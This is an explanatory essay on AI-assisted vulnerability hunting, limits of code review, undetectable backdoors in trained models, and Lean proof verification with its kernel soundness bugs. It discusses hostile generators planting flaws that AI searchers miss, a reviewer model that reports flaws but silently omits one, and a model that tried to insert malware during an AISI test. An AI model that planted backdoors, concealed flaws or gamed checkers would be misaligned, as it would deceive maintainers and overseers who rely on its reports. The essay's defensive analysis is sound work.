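Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that this work has an end and that defenders can win decisively. In the past, attackers could spend months of expert effort finding one flaw, while defenders had to cover the whole program with automated tools that missed much of what an expert would see. Mythos Preview closes that gap, according to Mozilla, because it can cheaply find every category of flaw that people can find. Mozilla also says that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it has seen from the model. It concludes that programs like Firefox, which people designed in parts they could understand, contain a finite number of flaws and that defenders can find them all.

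A program could have a finite number of flaws and still have more than anyone will ever fix. About two weeks after releasing Firefox 150, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not reached the end of the old bugs. After radare2's maintainer had fixed everything that an OpenAI bug-hunting programme found early in the year, Mythos found 372 more bugs.

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Eric Rescorla, 2004) argues that finding and fixing a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same one. That is unlikely if a program has thousands of flaws and everyone searches in different places. Publishing the fix may then mainly help attackers reach people who are slow to update. From his data, Rescorla could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, as they would if the number of remaining flaws were barely falling.

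The argument can be put as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw independently, *S* the harm from an attack that nobody knows how to stop, and *D* the cost of disclosure, including the repair work and the attacks on people who have not updated. Finding the flaw is worthwhile if

*p* × *S* > *D*

If *S* is 100 and *D* is 5, *p* has to be above 5%.

AI probably raises *p*. Attackers and defenders who use similar models should tend to find the same flaws, so each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would also find. Anthropic's ledger offers some support for this. More than a fifth of its entries described the same bug as another entry, which suggests that repeated searches by related models often find the same bugs. However, some of those pairs may be two symptoms of one bug, both found by the same search.

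AI also makes flaws easier to find, but it can raise *D* by making unpatched machines easier to attack. The effect depends largely on how quickly people install updates. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided patches reach users quickly.

So far, there is little sign that attackers have used these flaws. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 it credits to Anthropic, and SecurityWeek reported that nobody had publicly described an attack using any of the 188 curl vulnerabilities catalogued by then. Either most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, which weakens the case for fixing them quickly, or the fixes arrived in time. Neither count would include attacks that nobody noticed.

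Two years after Rescorla's paper, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reported more encouraging results in *Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?* (2006). They traced vulnerabilities through fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Over seven and a half years, people reported flaws in the oldest code less and less often, but the decline was slow. The median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years, and they still made up 62% of all reported vulnerabilities.

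When defenders find fewer flaws over time, few may remain, or the defenders may have found most of what their methods can detect. The second explanation seems partly true of OpenBSD, because Mythos found old bugs there twenty years later.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 40 in common. The second search found 40% of the flaws that the first had found, so it probably found about 40% of all the flaws. That implies a total of about 80/0.4, or 200. Together the searches found 140, so about 60 remain. But if both models miss the same kinds of flaw, the searches are not independent. Their results then overlap more, and the estimate is too low, perhaps by a lot.

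### How fast new code adds flaws

Even a perfect search of today's code would not settle the matter, because programmers keep adding more. Suppose that each year defenders remove a fraction *f* of the flaws in a program, and new code adds *a* flaws. If *N* is the number at the start of one year, the number at the start of the next is

(1 − *f*)*N* + *a*

The number of flaws settles at *a*/*f*, where as many are added as removed. In this model, flaws never run out unless new code stops adding them.

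Ozment and Schechter found at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the code that each new version of OpenBSD added or changed. At that rate, a million new lines a year would add 33 vulnerabilities. If defenders removed half of all vulnerabilities each year, the number remaining would level off at 66. If AI then wrote 45 times as much code with the same density of vulnerabilities, the number would level off at 2,970.

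The true density is surely higher, because that figure covers only flaws found by 2006. The 372 reports on radare2 amount to nearly 0.37 per thousand lines, about eleven times as many. The two projects differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but a stronger searcher evidently finds flaws that ordinary reporting misses. The volume of AI-written code matters more here than whether it has more flaws per line than human code, because it would need 45 times fewer flaws per line to offset the growth in volume.

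The most promising remedy is to catch flaws before release. In the example, a scan that caught 90% of new flaws would cut the number added each year to a tenth, and the total would settle at 297 instead of 2,970. Mozilla plans to scan each change as it enters Firefox's code, and Anthropic expects that models like Mythos will eventually make software much safer by catching bugs this way. Catching flaws before release also avoids most of the problems with late repairs, such as having to rush out an update or publishing a fix that shows attackers where users are vulnerable.

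Mozilla's optimism also depends on people being able to understand the code. In a footnote, Mozilla concedes that AI could produce programs too complex for people to follow, and that the complexity of bugs might then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. This concession is significant because nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. If software is no longer designed for people to understand, the experience with Firefox may be a poor guide to the software that replaces it.

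### If someone planted the flaws

As far as anyone knows, the flaws in Firefox, radare2 and curl were accidental. Nobody chose them to escape Mythos, so some were easy to find and others hard, and a better searcher could expect to find more of them. A hostile generator could plant only flaws that Mythos tends to miss, just as it could exploit the cut-off in OpenAI's reviewer. Mythos could therefore miss nearly every planted flaw, even though it found hundreds of accidental ones in Firefox.

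The method of confirmation also works best on certain accidental flaws, such as memory errors. A tool can detect these without knowing what the program is for, and they make up most of the CVEs that Anthropic has published from its scans. A planted flaw might instead let the wrong person read a file, with no crash or warning. Models do find access flaws like this, and Anthropic's list includes a complete bypass of the login system in Rocket.Chat, a messaging program. But to confirm such a flaw, the searcher has to know who is supposed to have access, and programmers often don't state this.

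Defenders still have one advantage, because they can search the same code again with every new model. This method found a 20-year-old Firefox bug that every earlier method had missed. A planted flaw would likewise have to stay hidden from all later searchers for as long as the code remained in use. Repeated searching helps little if the attacker needs the flaw to stay hidden for only a few weeks, and it works only if later searchers become more capable than the generator that planted the flaw.

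It is also uncertain which model defenders could trust to do the searching. Project Glasswing relies on the strongest available model being on the defenders' side. If that model were hostile, it could report 371 flaws and omit one. Pancake could test each report he received, but those tests would not reveal the omitted flaw. Defenders would need a weaker, trusted model to search the same code, which brings back the capability gap.

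The fixes would need review too. The OSS Scanner sends maintainers proposed patches with its reports, and the patches come from models related to the one that tried to get malware into a stranger's project during AISI's test. Nothing suggests that any of these patches is malicious, and pancake read and often rewrote the ones he received. But a lone maintainer with hundreds of reported vulnerabilities and a 24-hour deadline is under more pressure than Lasse Collin was when he gave up some control of XZ Utils, and has a strong incentive to accept the patch that comes with each report.

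## Proven limits on finding hidden behaviour by inspection

When a bug-hunting model finds nothing in a program, the program may be clean or the model may have missed something. A better model would miss less, but mathematicians proved long before AI wrote code that no reviewer can settle the question for every program. Checking a superintelligent generator may still be possible, because most of the known limits apply only if the generator chooses the form its code takes.

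### What no checking program can decide

In 1951 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none does. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it adds 1 to each number it receives. By contrast, it is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "delete", because that depends only on the text and not on what the program does.

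Inspection is difficult because a program's behaviour can depend on the answer to a hard mathematical question. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks the even numbers in order and does something forbidden only if it finds an exception, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong, but they don't show what the program would do later. A reviewer that could judge all such programs would have a general method for predicting whether a search ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

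Fred Cohen applied similar reasoning to malicious programs in the 1980s. By a computer virus he meant one that infects others, which is to say that it changes their code so that they carry a copy of it, perhaps in altered form. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed by contradiction that no program can detect every virus without error:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists, which can examine any program and correctly answer whether it is a virus.
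2. Someone could then write a program that runs this detector on itself and does the opposite of what the answer predicts.
3. If the detector answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
4. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so it is one.
5. The detector is wrong either way, so it was not perfect.

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes that automated code review can never give total guarantees. This is true of a reviewer that must judge every program correctly, but code review does not have to meet that requirement.

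### The right to refuse

A maintainer can reject the Goldbach program without settling Goldbach's conjecture. They can ask why a login page needs to search for prime numbers, and close the pull request if there is no good answer. Cohen's contradictory program would also look odd in an ordinary change, because it would have to contain a working copy of its own reviewer.

Reviewers can choose to accept only programs they can show are safe, and reject everything else. If their method is sound and they limit how long they spend on each program, they always reach a verdict and never accept an unsafe program. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because they also reject some safe programs and so don't decide exactly which programs are safe.

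Suppose reviewers want to stop programs from changing the file that holds users' passwords. They could require a program's code to spell out the name of every file it changes, with the password file not among them, and to have no other way of changing files. A simple scan can check this. The scan would also reject a program that works out file names as it runs, even if that program would never change the password file.

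Pérez-Acle proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Any sound rulebook that is *n* bits long leaves out a safe program of about *n* bits, so a longer rulebook still leaves one out. Pérez-Acle recommends using a checkable list rather than trying to classify every program. The list would include every program the reviewers must allow and none they must refuse, and could include or omit any others.

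Reviewers who reject a program's text can sometimes still keep what the program does. For many prohibitions, the author can put the program inside a wrapper that stops it just before any forbidden action. The wrapped program is safe whatever is inside it. If the original was already safe, the wrapper never intervenes and only makes the program somewhat slower. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) makes the related point that a system restricted to displaying files cannot spread a virus, but would be useless for developing software.

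A wrapper works only if it can recognise the forbidden action when it is about to happen, and not every rule is like that. Pérez-Acle compares three:

- **Never perform a forbidden action.** Someone who watches for long enough will catch every violation, but no amount of watching can clear every safe program.
- **Never reveal a secret.** Here the program's public report must be the same whichever of two secret memos it receives. Two reports that agree so far may differ later. If one report is shorter, the program may have finished it or may just be slow. So no general method can confirm every leak, or every absence of one.
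- **Always answer eventually.** An answer today is no guarantee for the next request, and a long silence may still end in an answer. Again, no general method can confirm either side.

A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because reviewers can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must sometimes run for nearly the whole limit. Checking a program meant to run for a year could therefore take nearly a year.

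Difficult cases seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction arises in adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This suggests that a generator is unlikely to produce a difficult case by accident, but a hostile generator could search for one. Refusing difficult cases is therefore more important when the author may be hostile.

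The amount of work created by refusing a change depends on who has to rewrite the code. Suppose reviewers turn back 200 harmless changes a day because they can't follow them. If human authors need three hours to simplify each one, that takes 600 hours a day. A capable generator might simplify each one in minutes. The remaining work would mainly be the second review, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes per change. So using the right to refuse may create less work as generators improve. A superintelligent generator should be very good at writing clear code, so a claim from it that a routine task needed incomprehensible code would be suspicious.

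Refusing code that reviewers can't understand may exclude useful code that is hard to read for good reasons, such as speed. Reviewers can also be wrong about whether they understand code. Strong models' wrong answers often looked sound to the models that checked them, and a hostile generator could write harmful code that seemed clear. A mechanical rule, such as the one about file names, doesn't depend on that judgement, but it covers only the danger it was written for.

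### When the source is clean and the program is not

Reviewers usually read source code, but a computer runs an executable, a long series of machine instructions that few people can read. A program called a compiler translates the source code into the executable. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his Turing Award lecture what could go wrong during this translation.

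Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a C compiler with two hidden additions. One inserted a secret password into the Unix login program whenever the compiler compiled it. The other inserted both additions into each new version of the compiler. Programmers write the C compiler in C and build each new version with the old one, so Thompson could then delete the additions from the source code and they would survive in every later executable of the compiler. Someone could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong.

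Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes it safe to use untrusted code. An attacker could also tamper with other tools that handle programs, or with the processor's low-level instructions, where the change would be even harder to find. The XZ Utils backdoor exploited a similar but simpler gap between the public source and the packages sent to users.

Rebuilding the compiler from its clean source does not reveal the problem, because the altered compiler reproduces itself exactly. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect it with a second compiler. In the simplest case, the supplier claims to have made compiler A by running A's own source code through A. The check has three steps:

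1. Use an unrelated compiler, T, to compile A's source code. Call the result B.
2. Use B to compile the same source code again. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B's instructions will differ from A's because T translates in its own way. But if A contains nothing that is not in the source, A and B are both faithful translations of it and should do the same job. They should therefore produce identical output from the same input, so C should match A exactly. If A contains hidden additions, B should lack them, and C will not match A.

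Wheeler tried this on four compilers. The method exposed a small Lisp compiler that a researcher had deliberately corrupted, and it eventually confirmed GCC, a large and widely used compiler, bit for bit. The first GCC comparison failed because the build process had reused part of an earlier result. Mismatches with another compiler, tcc, came from a known bug and two bytes that the compiler never set. So a mismatch can have an innocent cause, and finding it can take a lot of work.

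T can be slow, and can even contain hidden code, as long as that code doesn't affect this particular job. Wheeler suggests choosing a compiler with a different implementation and running it on a different kind of machine and operating system. It also helps if T is much older than A, since its makers could hardly have planned an attack on a compiler that didn't exist yet. But the old copy has to be genuine, so it should come from protected original media or be compared with several copies kept by different organisations.

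Wheeler argues that this method works despite Knight and Leveson's finding that separate programmers make the same mistakes. Two teams can easily get the same calculation wrong by accident, but they are extremely unlikely to insert the same self-copying backdoor by accident. This argument is good when different people wrote the compilers, but it fails if one hostile generator wrote both, or could alter both, because the matching backdoors would then be deliberate. Protecting against such a generator requires at least one compiler that it has never been able to alter. Copies from before AI wrote much code are an obvious choice, and storing some securely would cost very little.

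Even a perfect match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. The source may still contain a backdoor, so somebody has to review it, which is usually much easier than reviewing the executable.

### Backdoors in trained models

A trained AI model's behaviour comes from a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which people cannot read step by step as they would source code. The mathematical results for such models are less favourable to reviewers.

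Consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past applications. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that the company could still plant a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key could then change an application very slightly and get the decision they wanted. How well such a backdoor can hide depends on what the bank is able to examine:

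- Suppose the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. Then any model has a backdoored version that no efficient test can distinguish from it, because finding even one application on which the two differ is infeasible without the key. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
- Suppose the bank has all the weights and training data. Then the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. For one kind, it assumes that some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For the other kind, it assumes the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

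A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers rely on similar ones every day. A superintelligent reviewer would face the same barrier as a weaker one unless it could break the cryptography. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for one class of deep networks, even unlimited computing power barely helps to tell a tampered model from an untampered one.

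These results don't show that a backdoor in readable source code can be undetectable. In the proofs where the bank sees everything, the company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A model without a backdoor contains random numbers too, so the altered ones don't stand out. A login program has little reason to contain unexplained random-looking numbers, and a reviewer can ask where each one came from.

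The two settings overlap when a program includes a trained model or when the reviewer is one. A hostile generator that helped to train its reviewer might leave a backdoor that people could miss when inspecting the reviewer. This limit has not been proven for large language models, because the theorems about fully visible models cover much simpler or more specialised networks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

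Cohen wrote in 1984 that precise removal of a virus depends on precise detection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that backdoors in trained models can sometimes be removed without being detected. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

For example, suppose a program should multiply by 7 and keep only the last three digits, but an attacker has made it give wrong answers on 1% of inputs, including 123. To find 7 × 123 despite this, we can pick a random number *r* from 0 to 999, run the program on 123 + *r* (keeping only the last three digits) and on *r*, and subtract the second answer from the first. With *r* = 500, the program should return 361 and 500. The difference is −139, and adding 1,000 gives the correct answer, 861.

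Each question on its own is about a completely random number, so it has a 1% chance of hitting a corrupted input. Both answers are therefore right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the procedure and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. This works without knowing which inputs the attacker corrupted, or whether there was an attacker.

This works because multiplication has a simple structure that lets us compute one answer from others. The methods in the 2024 paper likewise need the true answers to follow a pattern. Some require them to be close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, and another covers a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The methods assume only that the model has good average accuracy, and it may otherwise be entirely malicious. An older defence averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input,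 but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all the nearby inputs as well.

Most software does not compute a function with such a convenient structure, but reviewers can still apply the same idea to executables. If a project discards the executable that a generator supplies and builds its own from reviewed source, it removes anything hidden in the supplied one without having to look for it.

### When defence is possible

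*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines which kinds of function allow a defender to notice a backdoor at the moment someone uses it. The paper models this as a game in which the attacker chooses an original function and a random input then becomes the trigger. The attacker makes an altered version that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original with an ordinary input or the altered version with the trigger, and has to tell which.

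With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If *d* is 1,000, this defence is reliable only if the attacker alters the function's answers on far fewer than one input in 1,000. The defender uses the function's answers on other inputs to predict what a normal function in the class would answer, and becomes suspicious if the actual answer differs.

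With realistic computing power, the defender's ability to catch hidden behaviour depends heavily on the form of the function. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Treating one rare input differently requires an unusually long series, so when all inputs are equally likely, the defender can raise an alarm whenever the series is too long. This check takes about as long as running the tree once. More generally, if an efficient method can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class.

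For circuits in general, which can represent very complicated programs, no efficient defence exists if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is again that one-way functions exist. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that people can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient test can tell which of two equivalent programs they started from. However, Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily find the trigger. Information about how a program was made can therefore help even when inspecting the finished program does not.

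In the game, the defender has to recognise a trigger when it arrives, whereas a code reviewer has to decide before anyone runs the program. The trigger is also random, whereas a hostile generator would benefit from choosing it. Christiano and colleagues say that defence in their game is impossible without this randomness. The result for decision trees is therefore a reason to prefer simple forms of code, but it doesn't guarantee that simple code is safe.

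### Which limits remain if reviewers set the form

If a generator may submit any program, Rice's and Cohen's results apply in full, however intelligent the reviewers are. Reviewers who restrict the form of submissions can avoid those limits for any prohibition they can state exactly, by accepting only programs that pass a sound mechanical check. They can avoid Thompson's problem by demanding source code and building it with tools the generator has never controlled. They can also refuse scrambled code, on which the impossibility result for general circuits depends.

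It is much harder to state everything a program must not do. A check might establish that a payment program never touches the password file, even though the program sends money to the wrong account. "Harmless" has no exact definition for a checker to use. Reviewers could require the generator to supply a mathematical proof with its code, but a proof covers only the properties somebody has written down.

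Trained models are the clearest case where a limit may still apply. Reviewers can refuse to use one where an ordinary program would do, but nobody knows how to write a large language model as readable code. Reviewers could instead supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, as Goldwasser and colleagues discuss in the 2022 paper. Such proofs add a lot of computation. They also work only if the bank or other customer already knows how to train the model and needs the company just for its computers. If the company also supplies the expertise, the customer has no agreed procedure to check against.

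## Making the generator prove its work: the Riemann hypothesis and verified software

Reviewers don't have to match a generator's ability if the generator has to prove its work is correct, because checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. In November 2026, people used this method to certify a 17-million-line mathematical proof, made with Claude, about a day after its release. Doing the same for software is harder, mainly because someone has to state exactly what the software should do.

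### How a weak checker can certify a strong author

A formal proof is a list of steps written in an exact language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, one rule lets the author infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". To check such a step, a program finds the two earlier lines and compares them with the rule. It doesn't need to understand why the author took that step. A proof that only a superintelligent author could find may be much longer than one in a school textbook, but each step is just as easy to check.

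Proofs about programs work the same way. Suppose a function has to find the midpoint of two non-negative 64-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, where *a* is no larger than *b*. The obvious formula, (*a* + *b*)/2, can go wrong because *a* + *b* may not fit in 64 bits. A safer one is *a* + (*b* − *a*)/2, with the half rounded down. Suppose also that the specification, the exact statement of what the program must do, requires the result to lie between *a* and *b*. The proof is short:

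1. *b* − *a* is at least 0 and at most *b*, so it fits in 64 bits.
2. Half of it, rounded down, is at least 0 and at most *b* − *a*.
3. Adding *a* therefore gives a result between *a* and *b*, which also fits.

These steps cover every possible pair, which no set of tests could do. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the checker can reject any program that comes without a proof.

The computer scientist George Necula proposed asking strangers for such proofs in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may use only certain parts of memory. Anyone who wants to run a program there sends it with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program what needs proving, then checks the proof. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the computer rejects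 the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy. The owner doesn't need to trust the supplier or even know who it is. Producing the proofs took the most effort, so early work kept to simple policies. AI has now greatly reduced that effort.

Most of the recent AI proofs use Lean, which is both a programming language and a tool for writing and checking formal proofs. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), its chief architect, describes a small trusted core, the kernel, and proofs that people can export and check with other programs. If the kernel works, a false theorem can't pass, even if everything outside the kernel, including any AI that suggests steps, is wrong or hostile. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, so users should check them as they would the work of someone trying to trick them.

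### The Riemann hypothesis, 20 and 21 November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof as a library of 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line every ten seconds would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or more than 23 working years.

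The next day, volunteers from the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the four criteria they used:

1. The formal statement has to be the right one. Alpöge's theorem used Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
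2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof has to be valid. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

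The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, a data file that could not run anything. Compiling Lean code can run programs that its author has put in it, which a hostile author could use to interfere with the check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which first set out the four criteria, describes compiling an earlier Anthropic proof in a sandbox for the same reason. That proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, had 13 million lines and exhausted the memory of the reviewer's own machine. Anthropic then lent the reviewer a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the review depended on hardware from the author's company.

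Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the first checks on the Riemann proof with Claude Code and published the results as they came in. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the exported proof took up about 62 gigabytes. A checker called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, or about 37 hours of processor time. Another, con-leche, needed just over three minutes on 64 threads, or about three and a half hours of processor time. Unlike in most code review, the hard work fell to the author rather than the reviewer.

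Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions that Lean users normally accept without proof. An extra axiom could have assumed what the proof was supposed to establish. The versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, that came with Lean didn't support one construction in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof. Newer versions accepted it.

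Claude wrote both the proof and the checker con-leche, so people who relied on con-leche alone would have been trusting Claude for both, which is a reason to want checkers from other authors too. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in a different programming language, and it and the official kernel gave the same result.

### Why people still had to read the statement

Lean can verify that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement people had in mind. In this case, the statement people had to check was very short. Mathlib's version says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2, unless *s* is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. (The exception for 1 is a technicality. The zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.) Readers also had to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which people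 had checked long before anyone needed it for this proof.

Some mistakes in a statement show up because they make it impossible to prove. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture so that the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 up. Six kernels accepted the proof, correctly, because the misstated claim is true. But 3 and 3 add up to only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested.

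Longer formal statements are harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is fairly good evidence against careless slips, which would probably have made the statement false, but poor evidence against a hostile writer, who would choose an error that left the statement provable.

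People can also assume too much when a paper comes with Lean code. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the roughly 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with a checked proof could easily have assumed that the code stated the main theorem.

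The written explanation may also differ from the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean proof does not follow the written argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. A successful check therefore guarantees nothing about the prose, although the mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the Lean proof. Similarly, a valid proof of some property of a program doesn't guarantee that the generator's description of the program is accurate.

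### The contest over the checkers

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The most serious kind, a soundness bug, lets someone prove a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several soundness bugs in Lean within weeks.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the first flaw, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed on 22 July. An attacker could exploit it only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. It did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, which runs the two in separate processes.

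Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this, but nobody had proved it. Kumar's disproof was false, yet it passed both the official kernel and nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that this time the recommended procedure was affected.

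De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that two unrelated bugs were to blame. The official kernel lacked a check in its handling of one complicated kind of data type. Nanoda had that check but lacked a different one. Nanoda's developers had already fixed this, but the disproof had been tested on a week-old version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. On 28 July, three days after the false proof became public, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small example and reported the kernel bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

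In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). The table lists the five bugs by the date of the release that fixed them.

| Fixed | What was at fault | Whether other checks gave protection |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel was vulnerable to hostile code in the same process | Yes, the recommended procedure was unaffected |
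| 28 July | The kernel did not fully check some data types | Only with an up-to-date nanoda |
| 21 August | Stored answers could change the result of a later comparison | Yes, nanoda rejected both known false proofs |
| 21 August | The kernel misjudged whether some expressions were propositions | No, nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 21 August | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Yes, kernels that don't use the runtime were unaffected |

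The runtime is the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), a third checker, lean4lean, probably did not have the bug that nanoda shared with the official kernel. But it did have the bug that was fixed on 28 July, because its author had copied the design of that part from the official kernel.

The security company Trail of Bits found another contradiction outside the kernel while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method. A function that cuts pieces out of text gave one answer under Lean's definition and another when compiled. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this mismatch to give a very short, invalid proof of the theorem. The developers merged the first fix about three hours after the report and the second five days after it. The proof relied on trusting the compiler,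 so listing its axioms would have revealed an extra one.

### Whether more checkers are enough

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Other systems, such as HOL Light, start from a few basic rules and derive complicated data types from them outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson also knows of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that also breaks down.

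The second argument soon looked weaker. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialised in security had found more programming mistakes in the official kernel and that nanoda had caught every one. In August, nanoda rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the stored-answers bug. These were deliberate tests, so they don't show that a second checker has ever stopped a false proof people would otherwise have believed. Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel still holds, and one of Lean's developers is now working on simpler kernels.

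A hostile author can defeat several checkers with several different bugs, as the Collatz disproof did. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of knowing an unfixed bug in each kernel. If one proof can combine the bugs, the chance of fooling two kernels is 1 in 400, and for five it is about 1 in 3.2 million. But if a much better attacker has a 90% chance of knowing a bug in each, the chance of fooling all five is 59%. Extra kernels therefore work best when bugs are already hard to find.

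The Lean developers have responded by adding more kernels and proving some of them correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean would include four additional kernels, and that one command could recheck a proof with all of them. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The official kernel then checked the proof.

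This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's code, but a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make it give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. To pass both checkers, a false proof would then have to trigger one bug on the Lean side and another on the Rust side. The response took 11 weeks, from the bug report on 28 July to the announcement on 15 October. The verified checker is also quick, needing about 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib.

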